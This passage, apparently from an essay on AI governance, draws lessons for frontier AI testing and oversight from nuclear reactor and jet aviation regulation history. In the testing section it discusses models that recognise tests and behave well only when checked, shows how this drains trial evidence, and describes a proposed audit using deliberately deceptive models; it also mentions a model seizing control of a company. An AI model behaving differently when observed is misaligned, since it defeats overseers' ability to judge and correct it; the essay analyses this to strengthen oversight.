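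*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles under close supervision and moving towards specific rules as knowledge grows. The AEC did roughly this, judging case by case in the 1950s, then adopting a siting rule in 1962 and general design criteria in 1971. Because the approach depends on having enough skilled supervisors, the paper also recommends that governments urgently build up expertise. The AEC ran short of reviewers in the late 1960s.

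### Tests on exact copies

An AI developer can run the same model millions of times from an identical starting point and lose nothing when it fails. Argonne could destroy BORAX-I only once, and De Havilland's engineers could not repeat a test exactly because no two airframes are quite identical. *Certified Safe* suggests that large-scale tests in a sealed environment might approximate years of the experience that the FAA gets from aircraft in service.

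Supporting a failure rate of one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. Running that many was impractical for reactors, but it is affordable for an AI model if the task is short.

The trials are informative only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Wasil and colleagues point out that models can sometimes recognise a test, and that a model could follow instructions only when it expects to be checked. Suppose a model recognises 99 percent of tests and behaves well in all of them. Then only 30,000 of the three million trials are informative, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no evidence of how it behaves unobserved. The Comet's test cabin also differed from the cabins in service, but no reactor or airframe could detect that it was being tested. More testing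 of the same kind will not fix this problem for AI.

Wasil and colleagues propose a check on the testers. Someone trains a hundred models, some of them deceptive, that all behave identically on a set of inputs. The developer then has to identify the deceptive ones by examining the models' internal workings. This resembles the Idaho tests because researchers create the fault on purpose to see whether their instruments detect it.

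Tests that are easy to repeat also help when a design changes. Boeing did not repeat the fatigue test after stiffening the tailplane of the 707-300, and a tailplane later broke off over Zambia. *Certified Safe* would require a company that changes a model to repeat a large, representative sample of its tests, many of which run automatically.

Nobody will stage a real pandemic or let a model seize control of a company as a test, so tests can cover only the steps towards such an event. Similarly, the Atomic Energy Commission tested small cores and scale models because it could not wreck a power station.

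### Discipline inside the company

Rickover's methods may transfer best to frontier AI because they relied least on knowing how a technology fails. Any developer can keep complete records, investigate small faults and give someone the authority to stop work. AI companies also have a technical advantage. They can store what a model did in every session, whereas airlines in 1958 resisted fitting a single flight recorder to each jet, and they can correct all the copies they host at once.

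Recent writers on AI put more weight on how organisations behave than on accident statistics. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites safety engineers' central belief that people can often anticipate catastrophes if they learn from near misses, and recommends that auditors check whether a company actively looks for hidden faults. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that organisational errors behind past disasters are recurring in AI development.

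*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended borrowing the safety case from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, though it acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of more dangerous future models. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers have taken the name and left out much of the method. British nuclear regulators formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers normally start one at the beginning of a design and maintain it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". AI safety cases are mostly written after a model is finished, and rest on testers having found nothing seriously wrong.

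The criticism is fair, but it is harder for an AI company to act on. When a pipe burst on Nautilus, Rickover's staff could find out what the pipe was made of and replace every suspect length. An AI developer can record all its training data and still not know which part caused a model's bad behavior.

Safety discipline also weakens under commercial pressure, even in an industry with a long record. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel liner three-eighths of an inch thick held in water at 150 times atmospheric pressure. *Book Review* recounts that the plant's owner had used a risk calculation to put off the inspection. The NRC had accepted an added chance of core damage of about five in a million, but its later analysis put the figure at six in a thousand, more than a thousand times higher.

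### Methods that experience had to correct

A harsher reading of this history is that the early methods did not work very well and experience made up for their shortcomings. Hamblin (2023), in *Thomas R. Wellock. Safe Enough?*, writes that the AEC did little to impose safety standards and often gave way to industry. John Downer argues that jets became much safer largely because investigators studied crashes. *Book Review* describes the AEC's plan as figuring things out along the way. The corrections were expensive, and by 1976 regulators had required 64 upgrades at one reactor.

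This reading is right about aviation but only partly right about reactors. Reviewers identified several of the worst reactor weaknesses before accidents exposed them. The ACRS asked in 1966 whether a melting core could break its containment, 45 years before Fukushima. E. P. Epler warned about failed shutdowns 14 years before the automatic shutdown system at Salem failed twice in a week. Harold Lewis's group complained that the NRC was neglecting small leaks and human error six months before Three Mile Island. In these cases, regulators' slow response to warnings was a bigger problem than the lack of a longer accident record. But nobody predicted the failure of the Comet's cabin, the loose plate in Fermi 1 or the explosion at SPERT-I.

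An AI regulator should therefore expect to catch some faults by reviewing plans and to miss others. The precedent is more reassuring when people can recover from the faults that are missed. A jet crash killed a limited number of people, and the containment at Three Mile Island held, so engineers could study those failures and change the designs. Most AI incidents so far have also been recoverable, but an engineered pandemic or a model that people could no longer control might not be. *Certified Safe* warns regulators against the "Lucretius problem", the mistake of assuming that no future harm can be much worse than the worst one so far. For harms on that scale, the better precedent is the reactor committee of 1950, which kept large reactors miles from the public until someone had built a containment.

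The precedent is harder to apply to frontier AI because companies now release new models within months of each other. Reactors took years to build, so owners could add pumps to a half-finished plant, but regulators still fell behind.
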